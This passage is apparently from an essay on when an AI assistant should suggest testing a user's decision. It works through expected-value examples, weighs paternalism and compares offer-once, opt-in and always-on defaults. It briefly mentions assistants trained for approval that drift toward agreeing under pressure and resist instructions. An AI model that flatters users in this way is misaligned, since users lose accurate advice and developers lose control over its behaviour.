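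A second objection is that the user may not know whose interests the mode serves. Anderson and colleagues want its objective to include her well-being, harm to others, and effects on society's shared understanding of facts. Those are worthy aims, but someone who signed up for a coach may not expect it to weigh her interests against other people's. Disclosure helps if she reads it. The proposal concedes that opting in doesn't remove all paternalism, because labels, defaults and menu design can still steer people, and it calls for outsiders to be able to audit those choices.

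Critics could also argue that companies could get the same benefits from instructions and menus, without changing training. Anderson and colleagues reply that a model trained for approval will keep working against such instructions. But in Naveed and Fain's experiment, a system prompt alone made the assistant much more accurate under pressure, which suggests that instructions can help considerably. The experiment used short conversations, so it is unclear whether the effect would last through months of advice. A company could test this now by offering the three roles through instructions, without first solving the problems of training on long-term results.

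### When a check is worth suggesting

Whatever mode the user has chosen, the assistant needs a way to tell decisions worth testing from decisions that aren't. Suppose the seller's next product would cost him $20,000 in stock. There is a 60% chance that it will sell out and earn him a profit of $15,000, and a 40% chance that nobody will want it and he will lose the whole $20,000. If he orders now, his expected gain is

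0.6 × $15,000 − 0.4 × $20,000 = $1,000.

A pre-order test would cost $300 and be right 80% of the time, whether the product is good or bad. If he orders only after a pass, there is a 48% chance (0.6 × 0.8) that he orders a good product and an 8% chance (0.4 × 0.2) that he orders a bad one. Otherwise he orders nothing. His expected gain becomes

0.48 × $15,000 − 0.08 × $20,000 − $300 = $5,300.

The test is therefore worth $4,300 to him after its cost. There is a 32% chance that it would stop him from ordering a bad product, which saves him $6,400 on average, and a 12% chance that it would stop him from ordering a good one, which costs him $1,800 on average. The test is worth even more if losing $20,000 would close his shop, and less if running it would make him miss the Christmas season.

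Before working through all of this, the assistant can calculate the most that even a perfect test could be worth, which is the chance that the plan is wrong multiplied by the cost of the mistake. Here that is 0.4 × $20,000, or $8,000. If a couple choosing a restaurant has an 80% chance of liking it, and a bad dinner would leave them $30 worse off than staying at home, the most a test could be worth is 0.2 × $30, or $6. That is too little to justify twenty minutes of reading reviews, let alone writing down a forecast. They will also find out tonight whether they like the restaurant, and can go elsewhere next time.

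Even when the stakes are high, a test is worth running only if its result could change the decision. If the seller had good reason to be 95% sure of his product, a failed test would lower the chance of success only to 83%. He should still order the product, so the $300 spent on the test would be wasted. With these profits and losses, the test is worth its price only when the chance of success before the test is between about 27% and 83%.

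The real difficulty with paternalism is that the value of a test depends on whose estimate is used. Suppose the seller puts his chance at 85% and the assistant puts it at 45%, as they did with the lunch box. By the seller's estimate, the test is a waste of $300, but by the assistant's, it is worth $2,900 and he shouldn't order without testing first.

The assistant should not quietly use its own estimate to decide for the user. It can explain that the value of the test depends on which estimate is more accurate, show him both calculations, and point out that three of his eight earlier launches succeeded, so that he can examine the reasoning himself. If he still prefers to order, the assistant should help him do it well. His wishes carry less weight if the $20,000 belongs to his sister, because the decision is then not his alone, and the assistant can reasonably ask whether she knows the odds.

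So an assistant should suggest a check when the ceiling is well above the money, time and worry the check would take, when a bad result would, by a reasonable estimate, change the decision, and when the user hasn't already said no. The estimates will be rough, and the ceiling is easiest to calculate for decisions about money. If a user is deciding whether to move in with her partner, the assistant can still ask whether the decision is hard to reverse and whether she could easily learn more first, such as by living together for a month.

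### Offering once, opting in, or always on

A developer could build this rule into an assistant in several ways, which differ mainly in how the assistant treats people who have expressed no preference.

| Default | What the user experiences | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer once and drop it | One sentence when a decision seems large enough | Reaches people who would never look for the feature | Easy to ignore, and few results come back |
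| Opt-in tracking | Records and reminders after she turns them on | Clear consent and fuller results | Probably attracts people who are already careful |
| Always on | A forecast and a follow-up for every decision | The most data | Interrupts people and records them without real agreement |

Always-on tracking looks worse when the assistant's mistakes are counted. Suppose one conversation in 100 concerns a decision worth testing, and the assistant recognises 90% of these but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. In 10,000 conversations it would make 90 useful suggestions and 495 needless ones, about 85% of the total. People will hardly mind if each suggestion is a single sentence, but if each opens a form, they will learn to click through it, even when the decision is worth testing.

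Opt-in tracking avoids this but misses the overconfident seller. Offering a check once reaches him and is unobtrusive enough to fit both companies' respect for users' choices. The two work well together. The assistant offers a check once for each large decision and asks separately before storing anything or scheduling a reminder, since a person who wants help designing a test may not want anyone to know how it went. If a user declines several offers in a row, the assistant should stop making them and leave the setting where the user can find it. This behaviour would fit among the guidelines in OpenAI's chain of command. Mowshowitz explains that guidelines are weak defaults that users can override by implication, so a curt "just help me order it" would be enough to override this one.

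A developer can test whether the offer helps by randomly withholding it from some of the users who qualify, then comparing everyone in the two groups, including the people who declined. If one seller in five accepts and gains $4,300 on average, this one-sentence offer produces a large average gain of $860 across all the sellers who received it.
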